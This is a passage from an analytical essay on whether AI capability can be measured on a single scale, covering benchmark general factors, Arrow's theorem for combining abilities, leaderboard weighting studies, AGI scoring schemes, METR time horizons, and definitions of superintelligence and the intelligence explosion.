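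Model size remains a possible explanation, because developers often release large and small models at the same time. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose reliably with size.

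Whether to treat size as a distortion depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which of two models will do better at an unfamiliar task has good reason to consider size, just as someone hiring a babysitter would consider age. But if size explains the correlations between test scores, those correlations don't show that models have a common mental ability, because a larger model might just have room for more separate skills.

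The models are also less independent than people are. They are trained on overlapping internet text, so a model trained on more of this text will have covered more of the material for many different tests. Many entries on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues point out that this makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families of models. Ilić and Gignac obtained similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, but removing models with similar names would not remove all the related ones.

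Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. If a company prepares its models for all the well-known tests, the scores will rise together even if the skills tested are otherwise unrelated. Researchers who study human intelligence do not face this problem on such a scale. Epoch AI mentions evidence that developers whose models anyone can download optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, which prevents companies from reporting only flattering results but does not prevent them from preparing for the tests.

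The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, so a set of tests with many such puzzles might have a much weaker general factor. But with ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the models' combined score on all three psychological tests correlated with the ordinary benchmarks at 0.86.

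Even if a general factor is real, it can be a poor guide to which model is best. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor and compared this ranking with the original leaderboard. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent by general factor. The top models have similar scores, so their order depends heavily on narrower skills and on how their developers prepared them.

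### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, a rich school may have the best orchestra, football team and chemistry laboratory in its county because it pays for each of them.

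The possible explanations for why AI systems' abilities rise together resemble the rival explanations of the general factor in people, but the contingent explanation places the cause outside the model. The abilities could rise together simply because the same company has the money to improve them all, even if they share no processes and don't help each other grow.

Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo, which defeated the best human Go players, could only play Go. A few years later, language models that had learned only to predict the next word on ordinary web pages began to outperform specialised programs at many language tasks.

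Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if any good training improved everything. But the spending isn't conclusive, because they might also buy the material because training on one industry's problems helps with others.

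Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Larger models had much more of the general factor, as we would expect in the deep world. Training models to follow instructions was associated with little change in the general factor, but with much better results on the part of the scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, that the general factor didn't explain. It was also associated with worse results on the corresponding part of MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning, though this was less consistent. The study compared models made by different people, so the training may not have caused all the differences.

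Epoch proposes looking for a benchmark that tests something unusual and that no model has seen in training. A strong correlation between scores on it and the general component would favour the deep explanation, because no developer would have worked on that skill. A low correlation would favour the contingent explanation. However, outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the leading models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may be unrepresentative.

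An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A developer could take several copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different skill, and then test every copy on skills that none of them had practised. The copies would start with the same size and earlier training, so neither could explain the differences. In the deep world, extra training in programming should also make a model better at diagnosing illnesses and planning journeys, whereas in the contingent world each copy would improve only at what it had practised. The result would most likely fall in between, with some kinds of training helping many skills and others helping few. Researchers could measure how far the improvements spread.

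The answer affects how much we can infer from an index. If the deep explanation is mostly right, a model with a high score should also do well at tasks that nobody has tested. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, the index may rank models accurately on everything developers care about but be a poor guide to tasks they have neglected. The answer also affects forecasts. Epoch thinks developers could keep improving models across the board under either explanation, but if the contingent one is right, they would have to pay for every improvement.

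### Adding people to the scale

A scale that works for language models may fail when it also includes people. The index depends on each benchmark having one difficulty for everybody, but different things are often hard for people and models. In a second test from Haznitrama and colleagues, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening empty ones. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. The models received a complete record of their moves, but several couldn't use it well and failed badly on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on that version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of what the pictures already showed.

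Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the relationship between model and human difficulty was close to zero or negative. The human data came from only 11 people, but they agreed well with one another about which conditions were hard.

In 2026 researchers ran into the same problem when they added human results to a version of the Epoch index. The results covered nine levels of test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as those in the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the reverse pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of such science questions, non-specialists with good general skills scored 22 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and the best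 model scored about 95 per cent. With only one capability value for each test-taker, the formula has to predict that either the people or the models will do better on both kinds of test. The researchers therefore left eight benchmarks that are easy for people out of their single-scale version.

To include those benchmarks, the researchers described each person or model by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. This version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

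The comparison between people and models came out differently for each ability. These were the results at the end of August 2026:

| Ability | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human level, including committees of experts |
| Agentic tasks | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above the average person, below experts |
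| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The science tests reward wide recall, and even people with doctorates in the relevant field scored only 43 per cent on one of the chemistry tests. A model can therefore beat every expert on such a test without being better at scientific research.

The four abilities are less firmly established than the general factor in people. The researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions their calculations produced a different set of abilities each time. They got a consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at every ability and that new models usually improve on earlier models in the same family. Because of the first assumption, we can't use the results to judge whether human experts really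 are better at everything.

Even then, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human levels differently, with the best models still below the average person at abstract puzzles but close to passing every human level at agentic tasks. The two versions fitted the available scores equally well. More human results would help decide between them, especially for agentic tasks, where the human levels are based on only a few measurements.

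## Combining separate scores into one ranking

The best AI models surpass people in some abilities and trail them in others, so deciding who is ahead overall requires combining the abilities. Many everyday words raise the same problem. Hedden and Nebel point out in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) that how democratic a country is depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and judicial independence.

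D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare combining dimensions with combining votes. An election turns the voters' rankings of the candidates into one ranking, and a judgement of overall intelligence would turn a ranking by chess, a ranking by translation and so on into one ranking of agents. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet every condition on a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. His proof applies equally well to combining rankings by ability.

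### Arrow's theorem with abilities in place of voters

Suppose we know which agents are better than which at each ability, but not by how much. Arrow's conditions for a rule that combines these rankings then look like this:

- The rule works whatever the rankings by ability turn out to be.
- The overall ranking covers every pair of agents (though it may include ties) and is transitive.
- An agent that is better at every ability ranks higher overall.
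- The order of two agents depends only on how those two compare at each ability, and not on any other agent.
- No single ability settles every comparison.

With at least two abilities and three agents, no rule meets all five conditions.

The proof is short when there are only two abilities, such as chess and translation. Suppose agent D is better at chess, agent E is better at translation, and the rule ranks D higher. Add agent F, so that the order from best to worst is D, E, F at chess and E, F, D at translation. D still ranks above E, because nothing about those two has changed. E ranks above F, because it is better at both, so D must rank above F. But D is better than F only at chess, so chess has outweighed translation for this pair too.

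If we repeat this step with the agents in other positions, chess outweighs translation for every pair. If the rule had ranked E above D at the start, translation would always outweigh chess instead, and a tie between D and E leads to a contradiction. So one ability settles every comparison, and an agent that is slightly better at it ranks higher however bad it is at the other.

*Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* extends Arrow's theorem to several people who each judge the options on several dimensions. Even if people's opinions on each dimension form an orderly spectrum, any method that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant.

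### Which condition to give up

People compare countries by how democratic they are, so their comparisons presumably don't meet all of Arrow's conditions. The same may be true of intelligence, and each condition we drop leads to a different way of ranking agents.

If we rank one agent above another whenever it is better at most abilities, the ranking may not be transitive. Suppose the order from best to worst is D, E, F at chess; E, F, D at translation; and F, D, E at navigation. Then D beats E at two of the three, E beats F at two, and F beats D at two.

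Average rank avoids circles, but adding or removing one agent can change the order of the others. In the earlier example, A and C tied on average rank. If B dropped out, C would be ahead with an average of 1.33 to A's 1.67, although neither agent had changed. Any score that depends on who else took the test, such as a percentile, can have this problem.

Another option is to design a rule only for the rankings that occur. If agents ranked in the same order on every ability, there would be nothing to reconcile. Abilities are positively correlated in people and in language models, which makes conflicts less common but doesn't rule them out. Someone who wants a scale for future agents also can't assume that these correlations will hold.

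We could also allow some pairs to remain unranked, for example by ranking an agent above another only when it dominates it.

The remaining option is to use more information than the order of the agents on each ability. If we know that one agent is 45 marks ahead at chess and 40 marks behind at translation, and a mark is worth the same in both, we can add up the marks. Totals let us compare every pair of agents without producing cycles, the comparison doesn't depend on other agents, and no single ability decides every result. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out composite scores, but it does confirm that they need comparable units or some substitute for them. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches a similar conclusion about human welfare: whether a good method exists depends on how well we can measure the dimensions and compare them with each other.

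Hedden and Nebel consider a harder case, in which the dimensions need different types of scale. For example, we might measure an agent's speed in seconds but only rank agents by creativity. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which implies, roughly, that if we have no way to compare the two types, an overall ranking that meets conditions like Arrow's can depend on only one of them. They respond with a framework for making qualitative comparisons across dimensions. For instance, we might judge that the gap between a beginner and a chess master is bigger than the gap between two professional translators, without giving either gap a number.

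### Six benchmarks and 4,576 models

Developers usually treat a percentage point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another, but they still have to choose how to weight the benchmarks. In the preprint *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tested how much the choice of weights matters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao ranked 4,576 models by their scores, using 10,000 sets of random weights. In 38 per cent of the draws, the top model was different from the one that led with equal weights, and 23 different models came first at least once. They repeated the test with weights that varied more or less widely. The middle column gives the standard deviation of a weight around its average of one sixth, calculated from their settings.

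| How widely the weights varied | Typical distance from one sixth | Leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 29 points | 63% |
| All divisions equally likely | 14 points | 38% |
| Moderately | 7 points | 19% |
| Slightly | 5 points | 12% |

The 38 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much we should expect sensible people to disagree. When all divisions of the weight are equally likely, nearly one draw in five gives a single benchmark more than half of the total. But the leader still changed in 12 per cent of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and those weights would be hard to call unreasonable.

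The model that ranked first with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. That is still in the top tenth, but someone who needed a model for mathematics could have found 440 better ones.

Equal weights also counted the same thing twice, since scores on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a rank correlation of 0.96. To measure such overlap, Sha and Zhao calculate an "effective dimensionality", which was 1.7 for these benchmarks. It would be 6 if they measured six unrelated things of equal importance and 1 if they all measured the same thing.

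When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, but nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The old and new rankings agreed closely enough that only about 3 per cent of pairs of models can have changed order. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to overlap as little as possible, about 8 per cent of pairs changed order and only five of the original top ten remained in the top ten.

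On this leaderboard, the weights strongly affected which model ranked first but had much less effect on the order of two randomly chosen models.

### When two benchmarks conflict

Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (soft reasoning) had a rank correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Sha and Zhao prove that no composite of two benchmarks with such a negative correlation can represent both well.

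First we convert both sets of scores to the same average and spread. If the correlation between them is ρ and the weights are w₁ for MATH and w₂ for MuSR, the composite's correlation with MATH is

(w₁ + w₂ρ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ).

Its correlation with MuSR is the same expression with w₁ and w₂ swapped. Putting more weight on MATH raises the composite's correlation with MATH and lowers its correlation with MuSR. The best compromise is therefore the point where the two correlations are equal, which happens when the weights are equal. Both correlations are then

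(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

When ρ is −0.64, the limit on the correlation is √0.18, or 0.42, and a composite at that limit accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in each benchmark. The limit rises to 0.87 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.96.

Using a cleverer formula or adding other tests would not help. The correlations of any score at all with the two benchmarks can add up to at most √(2 + 2ρ), which is 0.85 here, so they can't both be above 0.42. (The theorem is about ordinary correlations, and Sha and Zhao apply it to rank correlations, so 0.42 is approximate.)

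This is a clear example of a single number failing, but only for those 188 models, which had published scores on each part of the benchmarks. Well-known models were over-represented among them. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference between the subset and the full set largely to model size. This is doubtful, because when they allowed for size, the correlation barely changed in the subset and fell only to 0.32 in the full set.

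How models were selected for the subset may explain this better. If models become well known by being excellent at something, a well-known model that is weak at mathematics will usually be strong at something else. The same effect could appear whenever evaluators compare only well-known models.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to combine abilities into one score. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests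 for each, and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

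GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three. It therefore ranks higher whatever the weights, as long as at least one of those seven abilities has a positive weight.

The weights affect the totals. GPT-5's total could be anything from 0 per cent, if only storing memories counted, to 100 per cent, if only mathematics did. Smaller changes matter too. Older versions of the theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we combine them and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 61 per cent. So we shouldn't read 57 per cent as how far GPT-5 had progressed towards human-level AI.

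Hendrycks and colleagues weight the separate scores equally to emphasise breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to form any new long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting all the separate scores along with the total.

Whether a system counts as AGI under their definition does not depend on the weights, because under any weighting that counts all ten abilities, a system can reach 100 per cent only by getting full marks on every one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads the definition as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the full profile, which GPT-5 did not have. People can still disagree about which abilities belong on the list and what should earn full marks.

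### Arithmetic and geometric averages

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and *p* determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. As *p* falls further, the result gets closer to the lowest score.

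| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The last row shows Fourati's measure, which is the average result as *p* goes from −1 to 1. Fourati starts from 58 per cent for GPT-5 instead of 57.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. It is 16 per cent only because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. Using one thousandth instead would give 31 per cent, and using one billionth would give 8 per cent. Nobody can measure abilities that small, so the figure depends on a technical choice unrelated to GPT-5.

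Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30 per cent for storing memories and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 per cent instead of 16. Most of the difference between GPT-5's ordinary average and its geometric mean therefore comes from its score for storing memories.

How we divide abilities matters even more with a geometric mean than with an ordinary average. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, which has five parts, but it scored zero on one of them, working out an unstated rule from feedback. If we use a weighted geometric mean within that ability, GPT-5's score drops from 70 per cent to 19. The more finely we divide abilities, the more likely a system is to score zero on one of them.

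The measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent, while the ordinary average gives it 58 per cent. As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that 24 per cent is closer to the 10 and 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a test's percentages depend on how hard its designers made it. With easier puzzles, the ordinary average would have been closer.

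Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a serious weakness. How much the weakness matters depends on the tasks. Managing a project for six months requires forming new memories, while answering a quiz doesn't. An ordinary average is a reasonable summary if most tasks use only one ability each, but an average that penalises weaknesses is better if most tasks use all of them. So evaluators have to decide which tasks they care about before they can choose the type of average.

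The geometric mean has the advantage of not requiring comparable units. Doubling every system's mathematics score would multiply all the geometric means by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But it does require a true zero on every scale, which benchmarks rarely have, since a system that fails every question may still have enough of the ability to answer easier ones.

### The search for equal units

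Adding up marks assumes that equal differences in marks represent equal differences in ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability meets this assumption. We have to infer the tested skill from the score, and then the capability we care about from that skill. These steps usually preserve the order of two systems, but usually not the size of the difference between them.

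Lewis illustrates this with football. We can measure running speed in metres per second, and faster players are better, other things being equal. But a player who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football. Similarly, the last fraction of a per cent may matter most for an autopilot, whereas even occasional success could be worth a great deal for a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs.

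Some measures do have units that are equal in some respect. We can use chess ratings to estimate the odds that one player will beat another, and equal differences in rating mean equal changes in those odds. But the best chess programs never lose to people, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the S-shaped curve that its designers assumed.

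If Lewis is right that we know only how agents rank on each ability, we again face the problem that Arrow described.

Human working time looks like the best candidate for a common unit. An hour is the same length whether someone spends it programming or translating, and zero hours is a true zero. METR's time horizons already measure AI systems in this unit. Lewis says that time horizons have grown in a similar way in many domains, though the measurements outside METR's main tests are less rigorous. METR compared domains in 2025 and found that the leading systems' time horizons were far shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for programming or mathematics. We couldn't have learned this from percentage scores on benchmarks of different difficulty.

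Lewis doubts that equal amounts of time represent equal amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Equal steps in capability would then correspond to equal numbers of doublings, and Opus 4.6 would be about 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5.

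How we average scores can change a ranking. Suppose one system has time horizons of 960 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for operating a computer, and another has 120 and 30 minutes. The first system is ahead on average minutes, by 481 to 75. If we count doublings instead, which amounts to using the geometric mean, the second, more balanced system is ahead, by 60 minutes to 44.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to time its tasks when both worked on METR's own code. If METR timed only its engineers, the time horizons for programming could shrink by a factor of ten while those for other work stayed the same. Programming would then have much less influence on an average in minutes. Counting doublings avoids this problem if the factor is the same for every programming task, because every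 system's score would fall by the same amount.

Human time is a common unit, but it doesn't determine how much each domain should count. One solution is to weight domains by how much people pay for the work. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure something we care about directly. Weighting by pay would make sense for ranking systems by economic value, but it would be a strange way to rank them by intelligence, because the ranking could change when wages changed, even if the systems stayed the same.

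### Rankings that survive every reasonable weighting

Defenders of overall rankings can answer many of these objections without finding the one correct weighting. As in the example of the three agents, some pairs have the same order under every reasonable weighting, so ranking them involves no arbitrary choice. A ranking that includes only those pairs is also transitive, because if D is ahead of E and E is ahead of F under every reasonable weighting, then D is ahead of F under every reasonable weighting too. It gives up only Arrow's condition that every pair must be ranked.

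For example, a system might differ from GPT-5 only by scoring 5 out of 10 instead of 0 for storing memories, and 6 instead of 10 for mathematics. This system ranks above GPT-5 unless mathematics has at least 1.25 times the weight of storing memories. If no reasonable weighting favours mathematics that much, the new system is better overall. If some reasonable weightings count mathematics double and others count the two equally, the systems can't be ranked.

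Trying many different weightings can rule out most models as the best overall, even when it doesn't identify a winner. Only 23 of the 4,576 models came first in any of Sha and Zhao's 10,000 random weightings, although many of those weightings were lopsided.

Ranking the remaining pairs by how many weightings favour each agent would amount to a majority vote. It could produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happened with chess, translation and navigation. The count would also depend on the probability we assigned to each weighting, which is why Sha and Zhao's figures range from 12 to 63 per cent.

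People can disagree about which weightings are reasonable, so there will be borderline cases. This isn't a serious objection, because most useful distinctions have them. Some men are clearly bald, even though we can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

Units are a more serious problem. If we know only the order of the agents at each ability, stretching one scale can reverse an overall ranking without any change in the weights, as it did with the three agents' chess marks. Only rankings based on dominance avoid this problem. So anyone defending an overall ranking has to limit the reasonable units as well as the reasonable weights.

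Lewis accepts that we can often compare the sizes of gaps roughly, which makes this easier than his main argument suggests. He is confident, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Rough comparisons between different abilities, which Hedden and Nebel's framework is meant to allow, would let us rank many pairs in which neither agent dominates. If a system learns to translate fluently and becomes very slightly worse at chess, we can say it has improved overall. But we may have no way to rank a chess champion that can't translate against a fluent translator that can't play chess.

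## What claims that AI is smarter than humans require

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He points out that there is no evidence for a correct ranking of intelligence among animals as different as parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but most of its other abilities are weak by human standards. Kelly expects AI systems to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and he would rather call them "extra-human" than superhuman.

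But some pairs of minds can be ranked even if no scale covers every mind, so we don't need to know how a squirrel compares with an octopus to know how a machine compares with us. In the earlier example, B ranked above C whatever the weights were, although A's rank depended on them.

Kelly also predicts that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. Both this prediction and its opposite have a clear meaning. A machine that did outperform people at everything would be smarter than us in the sense of dominance. Kelly's disagreement with people who expect superhuman AI is therefore partly about what will happen, not only about what words mean.

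One of his reasons for the prediction is that engineers can't make a single design the best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. But a general-purpose machine could lose to every specialised one and still beat people, who face the same trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife has a worse blade than a chef's knife and a worse screwdriver than a carpenter's, but it is better than bare hands at both jobs.

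Kelly's other reason is that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although different machines can outrun us, outlift us and cut more precisely. This is better evidence about physical machines than about software, because it is hard to combine a crane with a scalpel, but one computer can run a chess program, a translation program and a third program that passes each task to the right one. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence.

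### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity, but they still expect AI to surpass us, with fatal results. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and us.

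Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in our brains explains such facts. They think we can use the label before we understand what it refers to, just as people used fire before they understood combustion.

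Brains alone don't explain the prizes. A chemist also relies on universities, instruments and centuries of written results, and a person who grew up without any of these would not win a prize. Barack and Jaegle would count such things as part of what is intelligent. But chimpanzees that grow up among people don't become chemists, so surroundings can't explain the whole difference between chimpanzees and humans.

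The prizes also don't show that one ability explains the gap. Humans might be ahead because of a combination of language, planning, cooperation and skilled hands. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "spark of generality" that separates us from chimpanzees, which suggests a single cause. But their reply to objections like Kelly's doesn't depend on there being one, because one kind of mind can be far ahead of another at nearly everything that gives power over the world, whatever the cause.

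### Superintelligence as dominance

The best-known definitions of superintelligence require it to far exceed humans in all or nearly all domains. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

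Let *s*ᵢ(*x*) be how well *x* does at activity *i*. Good's definition then requires that, for every activity *i* and every person *h*,

*s*ᵢ(machine) > *s*ᵢ(*h*),

and by a wide margin. The machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best translator at translation. This is a lot to ask, but each comparison stays within one activity, so we never have to decide how many marks at chess are worth a mark at translation. We don't have to choose weights either, because every weighting puts the machine first. Deciding whether the machine is "far" ahead takes some judgement about the size of its lead, but we can make that judgement separately for each activity.

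Other definitions do need a common scale. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) suggests that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To apply this definition, we would have to compare the gap in overall intelligence between the AI and the human with the gap between the human and the mouse.

Even if many machines met Good's definition, there might be no single scale that ranked them all. One machine could be better at physics and another at politics, even if both beat every person at everything.

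Smaller leads are harder to describe without a scale. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares define "smarter-than-human" AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. They allow that top humans may still do better at a few tasks, so they appeal to a "fair comparison" across a wide range of difficult tasks. They don't explain what makes a comparison fair, and if the machine were only slightly ahead, the result could depend on which tasks were chosen and how they were weighted.

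Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence is more demanding but easier to apply. It requires that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with the machine in any practically important domain. A claim of superintelligence therefore depends less on how tasks are weighted than a more modest claim does. The claim that a machine has just reached human level depends most on the weighting, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term "human-level". They point out that there was no exact day on which computers began to play chess at a human level, but that computers were past that level by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

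### What "nearly all" and "of interest" leave open

Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, but counting exceptions has the same problem as counting abilities, because the result depends on how we divide activities. If a machine beats every person at 19 out of 20 activities and loses only at teaching small children, it leads at 95 per cent of them. If we then split teaching into 20 narrower activities and the machine loses at all of them, it leads at only 19 out of 39, or about 49 per cent.

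We can avoid this problem by naming the exceptions instead of counting them. For example, we can claim that a machine is better than every person at everything on a list except teaching small children. That claim is just as clear whether we count teaching as one task or several.

Naming the exceptions also helps us see whether they matter. For example, a machine that couldn't store long-term memories might be unable to run a company or carry out a long plan, even if it beat us at everything else.

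The words "of interest" exclude activities such as recognising people by their smell. Some limit is necessary because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Basing the limit on human interests is also less arbitrary here than in a general definition of intelligence, since the question is whether machines will surpass us at things we care about.

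But people care about different things, and their interests change. If people came to care most about whatever machines still did badly, machines would never surpass them in the domains of interest, however much the machines improved. Listing the domains in advance would prevent this.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any AI system will outperform us at virtually all intellectual tasks. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems have different architectures. This prediction is about performance across tasks, so it could turn out to be true or false. Different architectures are likely to have different weaknesses, but an AI system's weaknesses may not be serious enough to let people outperform it. The best chess programs, for example, choose their moves very differently from people and consistently beat us.

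### Growth needs more than an order

I. J. Good thought that ultraintelligent machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at all such activities could design better machines than we can, and those could design better ones still. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be put in order.

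Even if we could rank machines by intelligence, we couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent better than its designers, its successor is 5 per cent better again, the next is 2.5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last one, but the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink too fast, and a ranking doesn't show how large they are.

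The size of the steps depends on the scale. Chalmers notes that if Good's argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. If a score rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, its logarithm rises only from 1 to 2 to 3. Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponential improvements in computing and algorithms, so on his account those improvements raise ability only one level at a time.

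Kelly concluded that nobody had a measure on which AI's performance was growing exponentially. METR's time horizons have since grown roughly exponentially. But Lewis's objection applies to them, because a doubling in the length of tasks may not be a doubling in capability.

### Chalmers's version of the explosion

Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. He instead uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, and his example is programming ability. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or create weapons.

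Let G(*x*) be the level of G that a system *x* has, and let G′(*x*) be the highest level of G that *x* could give to a system it creates. The argument requires three things:

- We can create a system with more G than we have, so G′(us) > G(us).
- Among the systems that follow, more G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. If one system has twice as much G as another, the best system it can build has at least twice as much G as the best the other can build.
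- A high enough level of G ensures any given level of H.

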